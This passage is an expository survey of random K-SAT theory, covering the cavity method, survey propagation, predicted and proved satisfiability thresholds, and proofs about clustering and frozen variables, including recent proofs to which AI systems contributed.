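The clusters so far contain only solutions, but the full theory also covers groups of configurations that violate some clauses. At zero temperature, a state is a set of configurations with equal energy, connected by single flips, from which no flip of a finite number of variables lowers the energy. Let e^(NΣ(e)) be the number of states with energy Ne. The complexity Σ(e) counts states by energy, whereas the Σ(s) of the previous section counted clusters of solutions by size.

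Adding a variable raises the energy of some states and leaves others unchanged. This changes which states have a given energy. Those that rose by ΔE came from a lower energy, where there were fewer of them by a factor e^(−yΔE), with

y = dΣ/de

The surveys must therefore weight each outcome by e^(−yΔE). In the worked update, a contradiction violates one clause, so at finite y its probability of 7/64 is multiplied by e^(−y) before rescaling. As y → ∞, the contradiction's weight goes to zero and we recover the survey propagation equations above.

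The parameter y acts like an inverse temperature for states. It enters the one-step replica symmetry breaking (1RSB) free energy f(y), defined by

e^(−yNf(y)) = ∫ e^(N[Σ(e) − ye]) de

When N is large, the largest exponent dominates, so −y f(y) is the maximum of Σ(e) − ye. Differentiating gives both the energy and the complexity of the states selected by y:

e = d(y f)/dy and Σ = y² df/dy

Population dynamics gives f(y), and varying y traces out the whole curve Σ(e). In the satisfiable phase, f(y) rises towards zero as y → ∞, and −y f(y) tends to Σ(0), the complexity of the clusters of solutions. In the unsatisfiable phase, f(y) has a positive maximum at a finite y. At this maximum, the slope of f is zero, so the complexity is also zero, and the value of f is the smallest achievable number of violated clauses per variable.

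For solutions, we can get the complexity more directly by adding one variable. The new variable belongs to αK clauses on average, and a fraction z of the existing clusters can accommodate it without contradiction. But a formula with one more variable should have only α more clauses. The other (K − 1)α are surplus and have to be removed. A clause eliminates every cluster in which all K of its literals are forced false, so adding one multiplies the number of clusters by 1 − u₁u₂…u_K, and removing one divides by the same factor. The growth rate per variable is therefore

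Σ = 𝔼 ln z − (K − 1) α 𝔼 ln(1 − u₁u₂…u_K)

where 𝔼 averages over the distribution of surveys and, in z, over the number of clauses as well. This Σ is the maximum of the curve Σ(s), because each cluster counts once whatever its size, so its zero gives the predicted satisfiability threshold.

Mézard and Zecchina applied the theory to one formula with 10,000 variables and 42,000 clauses. They used the surveys to estimate that it had about e³⁴ clusters of solutions, and that the most numerous states, about e²¹⁶ of them, violated about 44 clauses each. A search that flips one variable at a time and never accepts an increase in energy should get stuck among these states. In repeated runs, it stopped at about 48 violated clauses.

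Mézard and Zecchina also collected 1,000 solutions of this formula with WalkSAT, a randomised local search program, and measured how often each variable was true. These frequencies closely matched the biases predicted by the surveys. They took this as a sign that WalkSAT samples solutions evenly as well. The comparison can't independently establish both that the predictions are accurate and that WalkSAT samples evenly, because the surveys give clusters equal weight and nobody knew how WalkSAT weighted them.

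### The predicted satisfiability thresholds

For K = 3 the complexity vanishes at about 4.267. The first announcement gave 4.256, an error that Mézard and Zecchina traced to a poor random number generator. Earlier replica calculations with broken symmetry had to guess the form of the solution, and they put the threshold at 4.48 and 4.396. Population dynamics needs no such guess, though it takes a great deal of computation. Mertens and colleagues used more than 10¹⁴ random numbers in a single run, and obtained

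α_s = 4.26675 ± 0.00015

Achlioptas and Vorobyev have since computed the zero with guaranteed error bounds while proving that the true threshold is no higher. The zero is 4.26678429 to eight decimal places, well within the original error. This settles what the equations predict for K = 3 but does not prove that the prediction is correct.

The large-K formula in the previous section, 2^K ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2, comes from Mertens and colleagues, who expanded the equations in powers of 2^(−K). It also follows from a first-moment calculation that counts clusters instead of solutions. Near the threshold, about N/2^K of a solution's variables are free to flip, by the argument that gave e^(−3α/7) for K = 3. If f variables are free and do not constrain one another, the cluster contains 2^f solutions, and giving each solution a weight of 2^(−f) counts the cluster once. Since f is roughly Poisson with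 mean N/2^K, the average weight is e^(−N/2^(K+1)). The expected number of clusters is therefore about

exp{N [ln 2 + α ln(1 − 2^(−K)) − 2^(−K)/2]}

Setting the exponent to zero and expanding gives the formula. The (ln 2)/2 term also appears in the first-moment bound for solutions. The other 1/2 comes from counting clusters, so for large K the predicted threshold lies half a clause per variable below that bound. The gap is 0.92 for K = 3 and 0.64 for K = 6.

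Higher terms of the expansion improve the agreement at small K. To seventh order, the series gives 4.307 for K = 3 and 9.938 for K = 4, compared with 4.267 and 9.932 from the full equations. *The asymptotic k-SAT threshold* (2013) calls locating the true threshold one of the best-known benchmark problems in probabilistic combinatorics. The cavity formula gave mathematicians a precise prediction to try to prove.

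### Two answers for the clustering threshold

For K = 3, the equations above first have a solution with positive surveys at α = 3.921, which Mézard and Zecchina identified as the onset of clustering. The table in the previous section gives 3.86. The values differ because the two calculations track different quantities and weight the clusters differently.

Montanari and colleagues weight each cluster by its number of solutions raised to a power m. Setting m = 1 counts every solution equally, which is the right choice for describing a typical solution, while m = 0 counts every cluster equally. The energetic calculation corresponds to m = 0 because it sets the temperature to zero from the start and so discards the entropy of the states.

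Setting m = 0 makes the calculation much simpler. In general, a variable can be forced to one value throughout a cluster or only biased towards it, and the equations have to track a distribution of biases on each edge. At m = 0, the equations for forced variables separate from the rest and need only one number per edge. These are the survey propagation equations, and they contain no information about variables that are biased but not forced.

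In random 3-SAT, the variables' biases begin to differ between clusters at 3.86 clauses per variable, but the variables are not frozen, so all the surveys remain zero. Surveys can be positive only if there are clusters with frozen variables, and the equations first have a solution with positive surveys at 3.921. The size-weighted calculation detects the change at the lower ratio because it tracks the biases.

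For K ≥ 4 the order is reversed. In 4-SAT, positive surveys appear at 8.297. This was the early estimate of the clustering threshold, which the size-weighted calculation later raised to 9.38. The energetic value is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the clustering threshold in general. Both calculations give the same satisfiability threshold, because it depends only on whether any clusters remain.

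### Testing the assumption of one level

The derivation assumes that correlations between distant variables vanish within each cluster, so that the incoming warnings are independent. It also assumes that there are exponentially many clusters, that the logarithm of their number, divided by N, is almost the same for all large formulas, and that the clusters have no further structure. Mertens and colleagues note that the theory doesn't specify how many variables one may flip at a time while staying in a cluster, except that this number should be a vanishing fraction of N. Mathematicians have confirmed the whole 1RSB picture for random K-XORSAT. For K-SAT, physicists could at least check whether the assumption of a single level of clusters is self-consistent.

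The assumption could fail if clusters gather into larger groups. The surveys would then vary from group to group, and a small change to one survey would grow as it spread. At the 3-SAT threshold, each survey affects about αK(K − 1) = 25.6 others one step away, so a change dies out only if its effect on each survey shrinks fast enough to offset the growing number of surveys affected. Mertens and colleagues followed the sum of the squared changes over many steps and found that it died out at every density they studied up to the satisfiability threshold.

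Clusters could also split into smaller ones. One can test for this by flipping a single warning and following the other warnings that flip as a result, which Mertens and colleagues call the proliferation of bugs. A flip can keep spreading only through variables that appear with opposite signs in successive clauses, which halves the number of routes to 12.8 per step. The flips still proliferate over part of the range where positive surveys exist.

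| K | Positive surveys appear | Stable above | Complexity reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.927 | 4.15 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 8.297 | 9.08 | 9.932 |
| 5 | 16.12 | 17.8 | 21.117 |
| 6 | 30.50 | 33.6 | 43.37 |
| 7 | 57.22 | 62.5 | 87.79 |

The first value for K = 3 is a more recent estimate than 3.921 and has an error of 0.004. The solution is unstable over part of the range between the density where positive surveys appear and the satisfiability threshold, about two-thirds of it for K = 3 and about a sixth for K = 7. As K grows, the lower limit of stability approaches the density where positive surveys appear, with a relative difference of order 1/ln K.

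Montanari, Parisi and Ricci-Tersenghi obtained nearly the same limit for 3-SAT, 4.153, in *Instability of one-step replica-symmetry-broken phase in satisfiability problems*. They also found that 1RSB always becomes unstable at high enough energy. At α = 4.2, the count of zero-energy clusters is in the stable range, so it is more secure than the prediction that a greedy search stops at 44 violated clauses.

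For every K from 3 to 7, the satisfiability threshold lies in the range of densities where 1RSB is stable. Mertens and colleagues took this as support for the conjecture that their thresholds are exact. They recommended a theory with more levels for densities near the point where positive surveys first appear. These tests apply to surveys that weight all clusters equally. Montanari and colleagues expected their size-weighted clustering and condensation thresholds to hold under such a refinement for K ≥ 4, but left open whether clusters of some sizes divide further.

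Stability rules out small departures from the 1RSB solution, but a quite different solution could still be correct, so measurements of the threshold remain a useful check. The largest disagreement with the theory comes from Lundow (2017). *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT* combined Monte Carlo data with an assumption of monotonicity and concluded that the 3-SAT threshold is at most 4.262, about 0.1% below the cavity value. The conclusion depends on the assumption, and extrapolation from small formulas has gone wrong before, as with the early estimate of 4.17. Achlioptas and Vorobyev's upper bound of 4.26678 is compatible with both Lundow's result and the cavity value.

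## Proofs that the satisfiability threshold exists and where it lies

The cavity method assumes that a satisfiability threshold exists and gives a value for it. In 1992, Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed conjectured that for each K there is a fixed density below which large random formulas are almost always satisfiable and above which they almost never are. They proved this for K = 2, where the density is 1. No one proved it for K = 3 until 2026, and it is still unknown whether that threshold equals the cavity value of 4.26678.

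### A sharp transition that might drift

Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that the transition is sharp for every K. For each N there is a density α_s(N) such that, as N grows, the probability of satisfiability tends to 1 at densities a fixed percentage below α_s(N) and to 0 at densities a fixed percentage above it. The theorem does not show that α_s(N) converges as N grows. If α_s(N) kept oscillating between 4.2 and 4.3, the transition would still be sharp for large N, but formulas of density 4.25 would almost always be satisfiable at some sizes and almost never at others.

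One way to exclude such drift is to show that the transition is narrow enough. The scaling window is the number of added clauses over which the probability of satisfiability falls from, say, 90% to 10%. According to Perkins (2024), in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, Friedgut and Jean Bourgain bounded the window by order N/log log N. This is barely smaller than the number of clauses, since log log N is only 2.6 for a million variables and 5.4 for 10^100. Emmanuel Abbe and Andrea Montanari showed that a window of order N/(log N)^(1+δ), for any fixed δ > 0, would imply that α_s(N) converges.

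### The proof for large K

A large expected number of solutions does not prove that typical formulas have any. The second-moment method therefore also uses the average of the squared number of solutions Z:

P(Z > 0) ≥ (𝔼Z)² / 𝔼Z²

For K-SAT, the ratio (𝔼Z)²/𝔼Z², where Z is the number of satisfying assignments, is exponentially small at every positive density. Two assignments that agree on a fraction z of the variables both satisfy a random clause with probability 1 − 2^(1−K) + 2^(−K) z^K. At z = 1/2 this equals (1 − 2^(−K))², as if the two events were independent. As z rises slightly above 1/2, the exponent of the probability that both assignments satisfy every clause grows linearly in z − 1/2, while the exponent of the number of such pairs falls only quadratically. Pairs that agree on slightly more than half of the variables therefore dominate 𝔼Z² and make it exponentially larger than (𝔼Z)².

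In *The Threshold for Random k-SAT is 2^k ln2*, Achlioptas and Peres made the second moment method work by modifying how it counts satisfying assignments, and proved that random formulas are satisfiable up to a density of 2^K ln 2 minus a term of order K. For K = 10, their lower bound is 704.94, about 99.4% of the cavity value of 708.92.

In *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, Ding, Sly and Sun (2014) proved that, for every K above some unspecified constant, the threshold exists and is the density at which the complexity computed from survey propagation reaches zero. They proved the lower bound with a second-moment argument guided by the surveys. Achlioptas and Vorobyev note that the proof of the upper bound, as written, needs K ≥ 3269, and that the proof of the lower bound needs an even larger K.

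### Carenini's two bounds on the window

For small K, progress has come instead from bounding the width of the scaling window. *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* (Carenini, 2026) reduced the upper bound to order N/log N for every K ≥ 3, the first improvement in more than 25 years. Suppose the window is N/r clauses wide. By a general theorem on sharp thresholds, there is then a set of order r specific clauses whose presence raises the probability of unsatisfiability by at least e^(−O(r)). Carenini showed that adding e^(O(r)) random clauses would have a comparable effect. But adding D random clauses can change the probability by at most about D/√N, because the number of clauses in the model she used already fluctuates by about √N. These estimates are compatible only if r is at least of order log N.

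That result fell just short of Abbe and Montanari's condition, and the method cannot give more than one power of log N. Carenini met the condition in a second paper the same year, using a different argument. *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability* (Zakharov, 2026) gives the new bound as order N^(1/2+1/K), which proves that the threshold exists for every K ≥ 3.

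The new bound also constrains the exponent ν from the early finite-size scaling experiments. If the window follows a power law, its width is about N^(1−1/ν) clauses. For 3-SAT the bound is N^(5/6), so ν is at most 6. It was already known to be at least 2.

### Why the threshold converges

OpenAI released another proof shortly afterwards, as one of 721 papers from an internal model on about 372 open problems. Gamarnik (2026) rewrote it for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*. The proof adds random clauses one at a time and tracks H, the number of clauses present just before the formula becomes unsatisfiable. A formula with m clauses is satisfiable exactly when H ≥ m, so the proof must show that H/N approaches a constant.

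A new clause rules out every solution only if all K of its variables are frozen, meaning that each takes the same value in every solution, and each of those values makes its literal false. If f of the N variables are frozen, this has probability (f/2N)^K. The first step is therefore to show that f is usually small.

If a variable x is frozen, then deleting x from every clause that contains it, which leaves K − 1 literals in each, must make the formula unsatisfiable. Otherwise, any solution of the shortened formula would satisfy the original with either value of x. So x can be frozen only if these few shortened clauses rule out every solution of the rest of the formula.

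A single short clause destroys all the solutions with probability (f/2N)^(K−1), where f now counts the frozen variables in the rest of the formula. About 2N^(1/K) full-length clauses are together at least as likely to do so, unless f/2N is below N^(−1/K), in which case the short clause almost never does. For example, suppose K = 3 and 20,000 of a million variables are frozen. A two-literal clause then destroys all the solutions with probability 1 in 10,000, and a three-literal clause with probability 1 in a million. But 200 three-literal clauses together do so with probability about 2 in 10,000.

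The probability that x is frozen is therefore at most the drop in the probability of satisfiability when the formula gains a few times N^(1/K) clauses, plus a small error. Satisfiability can only be lost once, so when we add these drops over all m, most of them cancel:

Σₘ 𝔼[f(m)]/N ≤ C N^(1/K)

The sum has order N terms, so the average number of frozen variables is at most of order N^(1/K). The number can be much larger near the threshold, but only while a few more clauses are added. With 40% of the variables frozen, each new three-literal clause eliminates all solutions with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%, so the formula stays satisfiable for only about 125 more clauses, however large N is.

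The second step bounds the variance of H. A standard inequality says that this variance is at most the sum, over all clauses, of the mean squared delay in failure when we omit that clause. Let q = (f/2N)^K. At any given moment, the omitted clause would have destroyed all the solutions with probability q. Without it, the formula survives for at most about 1/q more clauses, because each later clause is at least as destructive. Multiplying the two, and remembering that H has a cap of order N, gives a contribution of at most about min(Nq, 1), which is no larger than N^(1/K) f/N up to a constant. By the first step, these contributions add up to order N^(2/K) for each omitted clause. There are order N clauses, so

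Var(H) ≤ C N^(1+2/K)

H therefore typically stays within about N^(1/2+1/K) of its mean, the same power of N as in Carenini's window. This is much smaller than N when K > 2, so the transition must be sharp. The proof does not use Friedgut's theorem.

### From narrow transitions to a limit

H could still concentrate around a value that drifts as N grows. The proof rules this out by comparing formulas of different sizes. It splits the N variables into groups of N₁ and N₂, then replaces the clauses one by one. Each new clause uses variables from only one group, the first with probability N₁/N and the second with probability N₂/N. This produces two separate random formulas with the same average density as the original.

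Each replacement can only make satisfiability less likely. Suppose the groups are equal in size, K = 3, and the frozen variables are 10% of the first group and none of the second. An ordinary clause destroys all solutions with probability (0.05/2)³, or 1.6 in 100,000. A confined clause does so with probability ½ (0.10/2)³, or 6.3 in 100,000, which is four times as much. In general, the function x^K is convex, so the average of its values over the groups is at least its value at the average. If p(N) is the probability that a formula on N variables is satisfiable at a given density, with a Poisson number of clauses, the result is

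p(N₁ + N₂) ≥ p(N₁) p(N₂)

Mohsen Bayati, Gamarnik and Prasad Tetali had proved this inequality years earlier by adapting an interpolation technique from the study of the SK model. It does not control the threshold by itself. At the median density of H, the two smaller formulas are each satisfiable about half the time, and after allowing for the Poisson number of clauses the inequality guarantees only about 3% for the large one. The bound on the variance turns this weak guarantee into a useful one. Because H concentrates, a density at which 3% of large formulas are satisfiable cannot be far above the median. If λ(N) is the median of H divided by N, then for large enough groups

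λ(N₁ + N₂) ≥ min[λ(N₁), λ(N₂)] − 5(N₁ + N₂)^(−δ), with δ = (K − 2)/(4K)

We can now build a very large formula by repeatedly merging smaller ones, starting from blocks of r or r + 1 variables. Each merger can lower λ slightly, but these errors shrink geometrically as the blocks grow and add up to at most a constant times r^(−δ). For every n ≥ r², λ(n) is therefore at least λ(r) minus a small amount. Once the threshold reaches some value at a large size, it cannot fall far below that value at much larger sizes, so it must converge.

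The same merging argument explains Abbe and Montanari's condition. If the error at each doubling of N is of order 1/log N, the error at the j-th doubling is of order 1/j, and the sum of the errors diverges. If the error is of order 1/(log N)^(1+δ) with δ > 0, the sum is finite.

The proof gives no practical way to calculate the threshold. For 3-SAT, δ is only 1/12, and Gamarnik's bound on the total error falls below 0.01 only when the starting blocks have more than 10^55 variables.

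The method extends to some related problems. In random NAE-K-SAT, each clause requires its K literals not to have all the same value. Flipping every variable in a solution gives another solution, so no variable is frozen. Zakharov instead grouped variables whose relative values are the same in every solution, and proved that a threshold exists for every K ≥ 3. The convexity step fails for other problems, such as splitting a sparse random graph into two equal halves with as few edges as possible between them. Gamarnik says that the corresponding limit for this problem is still open.

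### A positive fraction of clauses must fail

Above the threshold, the best assignment might in principle violate only √N clauses, so the minimum energy per variable would still tend to zero. Gamarnik listed whether this happens as an open question. It matters for the physicists' approach because a formula for the minimum energy per variable could not detect such a transition.

In *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, Panchenko (2026) proved that at each fixed density above the threshold, there is an ε > 0 such that almost certainly every assignment violates at least εN clauses. The result holds for every K ≥ 3.

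The argument compares two densities a < b. If some assignment violates only εN clauses at density b, then deleting one variable from each violated clause, along with every clause that contains a deleted variable, leaves a formula that the assignment satisfies. So εN well-chosen deletions keep the formula satisfiable up to density b. But Panchenko proved that even the best εN deletions delay unsatisfiability by at most Cε^(1/6) N clauses on average. If ε can be arbitrarily small, this is much less than the (b − a)N clauses that separate the two densities. The formula was therefore almost certainly satisfiable at density a without any deletions.

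The estimate starts with how many extra clauses a formula can take before becoming unsatisfiable if one variable, v, is deleted. If a formula has just become unsatisfiable but would still be satisfiable without v, then neither value of v works. Clauses containing NOT v rule out true, and clauses containing v rule out false. Once the clauses without v are fixed, the two kinds arrive independently, so the probability that each kind rules out all the solutions to the fixed clauses is a product of two small numbers. The probability that deleting v allows more than u extra clauses therefore falls at least as fast as u^(−2(K−1)/K). For K = 3 the exponent is 4/3, which keeps the average number of extra clauses bounded as N grows. For K = 2 the exponent would be 1, which is too small to guarantee this.

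Carenini obtained the estimate for one chosen deletion, and OpenAI's model then extended it to many deletions in 3-SAT. Panchenko generalised the extended estimate to all K ≥ 3 and noticed that, combined with the known result that the minimum energy has a limit, it gives another proof that the threshold exists.

### The threshold as a variational problem

Since the minimum energy per variable, e(α), is zero below the threshold and positive above it, an exact formula for e(α) also locates the threshold. The zero-temperature Mézard–Parisi formula is one:

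−e(α) = minimum over trials of [variable term − clause term]

Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, a value that the trials may only approach. A trial is a guess at how the energy differs between the two values of a variable, and how this difference varies across any finite number of levels of grouping. The variable and clause terms correspond to the two terms of the cavity formula for the complexity. With a single level, the bracket is

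(1/y) 𝔼 log 𝔼ₕ e^(−yE₁) − (1/y) 𝔼 log 𝔼ₕ e^(−yE₂)

Here E₁ is the number of extra violations from adding a variable with its clauses, E₂ is the number from adding the surplus clauses, 𝔼ₕ averages over groups, and 𝔼 averages over the random clauses and surveys. If each variable is either forced or free and y is large, this expression is close to Σ/y, where Σ is the complexity from survey propagation. A negative complexity therefore makes the bracket negative and proves that e(α) is positive.

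The trial that penalizes both values equally gives zero at every density. By Panchenko's theorem, the satisfiability threshold is the largest density at which no trial improves on zero. This determines the threshold for every K ≥ 3, but an infimum over unlimited levels of grouping is hard to evaluate numerically.

### The survey propagation value as an upper bound

Any trial with a negative value proves an upper bound on the threshold, even if it does not describe the real clusters. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) uses a simple trial to get a bound very close to the cavity value. Earlier work had lowered the first-moment bound of 5.19 to 4.506 and then to 4.4898.

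The proof replaces three-literal clauses with random constraints on single variables. Each replacement uses a random clause whose second and third literals are decided by separate coin tosses. If both come up false, the first literal must be true. Otherwise there is no constraint. One can then optimise each variable separately, and a variable causes a violation when one constraint requires it to be true and another requires it to be false.

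The comparison between clauses and constraints must err in a known direction. Vorobyev exchanged each clause for three single-variable constraints and a correction term. After expanding the logarithms in powers, the error at each order is an average of

B³ − 3BC² + 2C³ = (B − C)²(B + 2C) ≥ 0

where B comes from the literals that are false in every optimal assignment, and C from the coins. The error vanishes if B = C, so the best coins imitate the real formula. Vorobyev's coins come up false with probability 0.05, 0.4 or 0.85, and these values occur with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. At α = 4.268, they give a guaranteed positive minimum energy per variable. The proof checks the final inequality in exact rational arithmetic, and a formal version in Lean covers the whole argument.

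Achlioptas and Vorobyev then replaced the three values with the distribution that survey propagation itself produces. They proved that the recursion, started with every survey at 1/2, converges to a usable distribution for every K ≥ 3, and that the resulting complexity crosses zero exactly once in a suitable range of densities. At the crossing the complexity is zero, which is not quite enough to prove unsatisfiability. But if the surveys stay fixed while the density rises slightly, the bound becomes strict. The satisfiability threshold is therefore at most the survey propagation value for every K ≥ 3. For 3-SAT this gives

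α_s ≤ 4.26678429403

They also showed that, for K ≥ 10, the large-K formula, 2^K ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2, exceeds the survey propagation value by between K²2^(−K)/10 and 2K²2^(−K)/3.

### The missing lower bound for small K

The proved lower bound for 3-SAT, 3.52, is much weaker and comes from analysing algorithms that find solutions below that density. MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi and Gregory Sorkin reported it but left a rigorous check of their numerical calculations to later work. Alexis Kaporis, Lefteris Kirousis and Efthimios Lalas obtained the same value independently. The proofs therefore place the 3-SAT threshold between 3.52 and 4.26678, although measurements on random formulas make a value far below 4.26 very unlikely.

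Proving the cavity prediction for 3-SAT requires showing that random formulas remain satisfiable up to a clause density of 4.26678. Ding, Sly and Sun proved the corresponding result for large K, but their second-moment argument does not extend to small K. In terms of the Mézard–Parisi formula, the task for 3-SAT is to show that no trial, with any number of levels, gives a negative value below 4.26678. Panchenko lists as an open problem whether the full and one-level thresholds are equal for every K ≥ 3.

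## Proofs about clusters, connectivity and frozen variables

The picture of clusters in the earlier sections came from the cavity method. Three physicists first confirmed part of it in 2005, for K ≥ 8, by counting pairs of solutions. In November 2026, four researchers proved most of the large-K picture and corrected the predicted clustering threshold.

### Counting pairs of solutions

If solutions form small, well-separated clusters, any two solutions should be either close together or far apart. Mézard, Mora and Zecchina (2005), in *Clustering of solutions in the random satisfiability problem*, tested this by counting the pairs of solutions that differ in a fraction x of the variables. There are 2^N choices for the first assignment and about e^(N·S(x)) for the second, where S(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). A random clause violates each assignment with probability 2^(−K). It violates both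 with probability 2^(−K)(1 − x)^K, because this can happen only if the two assignments agree on all K of its variables. The expected number of pairs is therefore about

exp{N [ln 2 + S(x) + α ln(1 − 2^(1−K) + 2^(−K)(1 − x)^K)]}

Almost no large formula has a pair of solutions at a distance x where the exponent is negative. For K = 8 and α = 170, the exponent is 0.032 at x = 0.01, −0.034 at x = 0.13 and 0.056 at x = 0.5. It is negative at every distance from 6% to 27% of the variables.

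This gap divides the solutions into groups. If solutions A and B differ in less than 6% of the variables, and so do B and C, then A and C differ in less than 12%. The gap excludes distances from 6% to 27%, so A and C must also differ in less than 6%. Any two solutions in the same group therefore differ in less than 6% of the variables, and moving to a solution in another group means changing more than 27% of them in one step.

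All the solutions could still lie in a single group. Mézard and colleagues ruled this out with a second-moment argument showing that pairs near x = 0.5 exist. As with single solutions, the plain count fluctuates too much, so they weighted each pair by how many literals it made true. The last step was a numerical maximisation over five variables. For K = 8, the two bounds establish clustering between α = 164.735 and α = 170.657, an interval covering about 3% of the satisfiable range.

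Within that range, the proof shows that there are no pairs at intermediate distances. This is stronger than the cavity prediction, under which such pairs are only exponentially rarer than typical pairs.

The method worked for every K ≥ 8 that Mézard and colleagues checked. For K = 7, the formula excludes some distances above α ≈ 84.5, below the predicted satisfiability threshold of 87.79, but the second-moment bound is too weak to complete the argument. For K = 3, the expected number of pairs at any distance up to N/2 vanishes only above α = 5.19, where formulas already have no solutions.

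In 2006, Dimitris Achlioptas and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi proved a result about frozen variables, also for K ≥ 8. According to *Frozen variables in random boolean constraint satisfaction problems* (Molloy and Restrepo, 2012), they showed that over a wide range of densities below the satisfiability threshold, the vast majority of variables in every solution, typical or atypical, keep their values under any sequence of single-variable flips that passes only through solutions.

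### What a typical solution sees

Clustering does not require a gap in the distances between all pairs of solutions. Even for large K, the expected number of pairs vanishes at some distance only when α exceeds about half the satisfiability threshold. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan (2008), in *Algorithmic Barriers from Phase Transitions*, proved clustering at much lower densities by studying the surroundings of a typical solution.

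To study a random solution of a random formula, Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan used planting, which first picks a random assignment σ and then draws only clauses that σ satisfies. The clauses are independent, which makes the other solutions near σ easy to count. But planting favours formulas with many solutions, since a formula with twice as many is twice as likely to arise. A property of σ and the planted formula carries over to a random solution of an ordinary random formula if the probability that the property fails under planting is small enough to outweigh this bias. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan showed that the number of solutions usually stays close enough to its average for this to work.

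The expected number of solutions at distance xN from the planted one is about

exp{N [S(x) − α (1 − (1 − x)^K)/(2^K − 1)]}

For x somewhat smaller than 1/K, the entropy S(x) is roughly x ln K, while the clauses contribute about −αKx/2^K. The clause term outweighs the entropy once α exceeds about (2^K/K) ln K, and a gap then appears around the typical solution.

Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan proved that the solutions shatter from just above this density almost up to 2^K ln 2. They proved it for large K, though quick calculations suggested that K ≥ 8 would be enough. They also proved that nearly all variables in a typical solution are rigid over the same range, and conjectured that all of them are loose below it. The relevant definitions are:

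- **Loose:** another solution, differing from the given one in a vanishing fraction of the variables, gives the variable the opposite value.
- **Rigid:** every solution with the opposite value differs from the given one in at least a fixed fraction of the variables.
- **Shattering:** the solutions divide into regions that each hold an exponentially small share of the total. Any two regions differ in at least a fixed fraction of the variables, and any path of single flips between them passes through an assignment that violates a number of clauses proportional to N.

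Reconstruction, the property used earlier to define α_d, means that the values of distant variables give information about a given variable. For a random solution and a random variable v, let p be the fraction of all solutions in which v is true, and let q be the same fraction among solutions that agree with the chosen one on every variable at distance r or more from v. Reconstruction holds if the average of |q − p| stays above zero as N goes to infinity and then r does.

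### Three thresholds where theory predicted one

For large K, all these changes occur near the same density, so we need a finer scale to separate them:

α = (2^K/K)(ln K + ln ln K + c)

The classical cavity calculation put the start of clustering at c = 1, with corrections that vanish as K grows. Wang and colleagues proved the following:

| c, for large K | Reconstruction | Single flips connect almost all solutions | Shattering | Typical solution |
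|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.871 | no | yes | no | all variables loose |
| 0.871 to 0.961 | yes | open | open | all variables loose |
| 0.961 to 1 | yes | no | yes | all variables loose |
| Above 1 | yes | no | yes | nearly all variables rigid |

The last row extends to α = 2^K (ln 2 − 1/ln K), which is still below the condensation and satisfiability thresholds. Earlier proofs had established shattering and rigidity only from c = 2 on this scale. Earlier connectivity results had stopped at about 2^(0.227K) clauses per variable and relied on moves that changed many variables at once. Wang and colleagues report that AI systems, including several versions of ChatGPT, contributed materially to the proofs, and that the researchers then reviewed and revised them.

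### When a variable becomes rigid

The change at c = 1 depends on whether the rearrangements that Semerjian studied stay small. A clause forces a variable if that variable supplies the clause's only true literal. Another literal in the clause must then become true before the variable can flip.

Without its third clause, Hayes's formula is (p OR not q) AND (q OR r), and one solution has p and q true and r false. Whitening gave stars to r, then q, then p, and flipping the variables in that order reverses p without violating a clause at any step. With the third clause restored, p must also change before r, so the requirements form a loop and no single flip can start the repair.

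In a large random formula, these chains of repairs branch like a tree. The number of clauses forcing a given variable in a typical solution is Poisson with mean λ = Kα/(2^K − 1), which is close to ln K + ln ln K + c. Let pᵢ be the probability that a repair at most i levels deep can free a variable. A forcing clause blocks the repair if none of its other K − 1 variables can be freed, so

pᵢ₊₁ = exp[−λ(1 − pᵢ)^(K−1)], with p₀ = e^(−λ)

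Wang and colleagues call this the hard-field recursion, since a hard field is an influence that forces a variable to one value. Writing pᵢ = uᵢ/(K ln K) for large K simplifies it to

uᵢ₊₁ = e^(uᵢ − c), with u₀ = e^(−c)

A fixed point must satisfy u − ln u = c. The left side is never less than 1, so no fixed point exists for c < 1. At c = 0.95, u starts at 0.39, passes 1 after eight steps, and exceeds 400 after eighteen. Nearly every variable can then be freed. At c = 1.05, u converges to about 0.72, and only about 0.72/(K ln K) of the variables can be freed, however deep the repair goes.

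To prove looseness in the actual formula, Wang and colleagues first showed that at least half of the variables have repair trees of at most (ln K)⁶ variables. Starting from any other variable, they attached these small trees wherever they could, then flipped all the variables from the leaves inwards. For all but a fraction 1/N of the solutions, this flips any chosen variable in at most 32(ln K)⁵ ln N flips, and every assignment along the way is a solution. This result proves a stronger form of the looseness conjecture of Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan, since the conjecture required only a nearby solution, not a path to it.

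Above c = 1, almost every variable belongs to the whitening core, the set of variables left after the procedure described earlier. Each core variable is forced by a clause whose variables all lie in the core, so changing one requires changing others. The proof shows that no set of core variables that can change together has between N/K¹³ and 2N/K¹³ variables. The smaller sets all lie in one small exceptional set, so reversing any core variable outside it takes a number of changes proportional to N.

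At finite K, the transition is noticeably above c = 1. Including the next term gives c ≈ 1 + (ln ln K + 1/2)/ln K, which would be about 1.35 at K = 1,000.

### Nearly determined variables

The hard-field recursion treats a variable as free whenever both values remain possible, even if one has probability 99.9%. For reconstruction, such a variable is almost as predictable as a forced one.

These biases build up from clauses that nearly force a variable. Suppose a clause contains the variable v, and all its other literals are false except one, which is true with probability 0.6. If v takes the value that falsifies its own literal, the clause is satisfied only if that other literal is true, so the clause multiplies the odds of this value by 0.6. Ten such clauses that disfavor the same value multiply its odds by about 0.006.

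The soft-field recursion tracks the whole distribution of these biases. It starts with the values on a distant boundary known and works inwards. Instead of counting all unforced variables equally, it gives a variable that is true with probability q the weight

f(q) = 2√(q(1 − q))

This is 1 for even odds, 0.2 for odds of 99 to 1, and 0 for a forced variable. Let m be the total weight, on the same scale as u. After one step, it becomes

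m′ = e^(h − c)

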